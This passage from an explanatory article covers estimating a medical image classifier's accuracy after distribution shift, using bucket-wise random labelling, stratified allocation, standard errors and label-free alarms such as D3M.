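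The other shift varied the share of patients with the condition from 5% to 95%, starting from 38%. Every method did poorly, particularly on measures that depend directly on this share. For example, a system might be right on 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones. When 38% of patients are sick, 85% of the patients it flags are sick, but this falls to 32% when only 5% of patients are sick. The wrongly flagged images look the same as before, so their confidence scores give little sign of the change. A hospital that moved a system from a specialist clinic to general screening would face this problem.

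### What a few labels can test

With target labels, the hospital can test the invariance condition directly. It picks a bucket, has a radiologist label a random sample of the target images in it, and compares the network's accuracy on them with its accuracy on source images in the same bucket.

On brightened images, VGG16's accuracy in its top bucket fell from 99.57% to 95.10%. Labelling 100 random target images from that bucket would probably have exposed this drop. The chance of finding three or more errors among them is about 87% at 95.10% accuracy, compared with about 1% at 99.57%.

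A sample that shows no difference is weaker evidence than one that does. If the model had the lower accuracy, the hospital would still find no errors in 20 labeled images more than a third of the time. The hospital should also test the buckets that hold most of the target images, since changes there affect the estimate most.

### Sampling in every bucket

The hospital can also use target labels to estimate accuracy without assuming invariance. Suppose the target images fall into three buckets.

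| Bucket | Share of target images | True target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Furthest from the boundary | 60% | 98% |
| Middle | 30% | 80% |
| Nearest the boundary | 10% | 50% |

Overall accuracy is 0.6 × 98% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 87.8%. If the hospital labelled only the images nearest the boundary and used their accuracy as the estimate, it would get about 50%. Labelling more images from that bucket would not reduce the error.

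Zhang and colleagues' 2026 comparison of 15 selection methods shows how this conflict arises. They define finding faults as choosing the images on which the network is least accurate, and estimating performance as choosing images whose accuracy is closest to that of the whole set. They use the raw accuracy of the chosen images as the estimate, with no reweighting, so a method that finds faults perfectly gives the lowest possible accuracy estimate. Some of the methods they tested choose the most uncertain images or those near the decision boundary.

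Random sampling avoids this bias. With 100 random labels, the standard error is

√(0.878 × 0.122 / 100) ≈ 0.033,

or 3.3 percentage points. The hospital can do better by sampling at random within every bucket and weighting each bucket's measured accuracy by its share of the target images. This is the same formula as the bucket estimate, but with target accuracies in place of source accuracies, so it has no bias even if every bucket's accuracy has changed.

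The precision depends on how the hospital divides the labels. The ideal number for each bucket is proportional to its share times √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy)), which here gives about 33, 47 and 20 labels. The standard error is then

(0.6 × 0.14 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.50) / √100 ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 points. Simple random sampling would need about 166 labels to match this. Dividing the labels in proportion to the buckets' shares, 60, 30 and 10, gives 2.9 points.

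The ideal division requires the target accuracies, which the hospital doesn't know in advance. It could use the source accuracies instead, but the estimate can then be less precise than one from simple random sampling. Suppose accuracy in the furthest bucket has fallen from 98% to 80%. The division into 33, 47 and 20 then has a standard error of 4.7 points, compared with 4.2 for simple random sampling and 4.1 for the proportional division. The estimate is still unbiased, but a hospital that suspects a large shift would do better with the proportional division.

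Measures for rare classes need many more labels. Han and colleagues' method uses target labels to guarantee that lists of plausible classes include the correct class for at least 90% of the images in each class. With two classes and 95% confidence, the method needs at least 42 labelled images of a class before it can leave that class off any list. If 3% of mammograms show a tumour, radiologists would have to label about 1,400 random mammograms to find 42 with tumours.

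### Raising an alarm

A hospital may only want to know when a model's accuracy has fallen, not by how much. This is easier in one respect, because an estimator that is always five points too high can still detect a fall. But an alarm alone doesn't show whether accuracy has dropped by 3 points or 30.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a method for raising such alarms. D3M draws many classifiers that are plausible given the training data and records the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the hospital's network on a sample of images. It does this repeatedly on held-out source images to learn which rates are normal, then raises an alarm if the rate on new images is unusually high.

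D3M is more selective than an alarm for any change in the data. If new images look different but all the plausible classifiers still agree on them, D3M raises no alarm. That is the right response if the classifiers are correct, but not if they all make the same mistake. The impossibility argument applies to alarms too, so D3M can't detect a change that affects only the labels.

An alarm also needs a limit on false positives. If the hospital tests once a week and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it should expect two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes. Labels can then show whether accuracy has really fallen, if the fall is large enough. With 100 random labels and an accuracy near 88%, a fall of three points is smaller than one standard error, but one of 15 points would be hard to miss.
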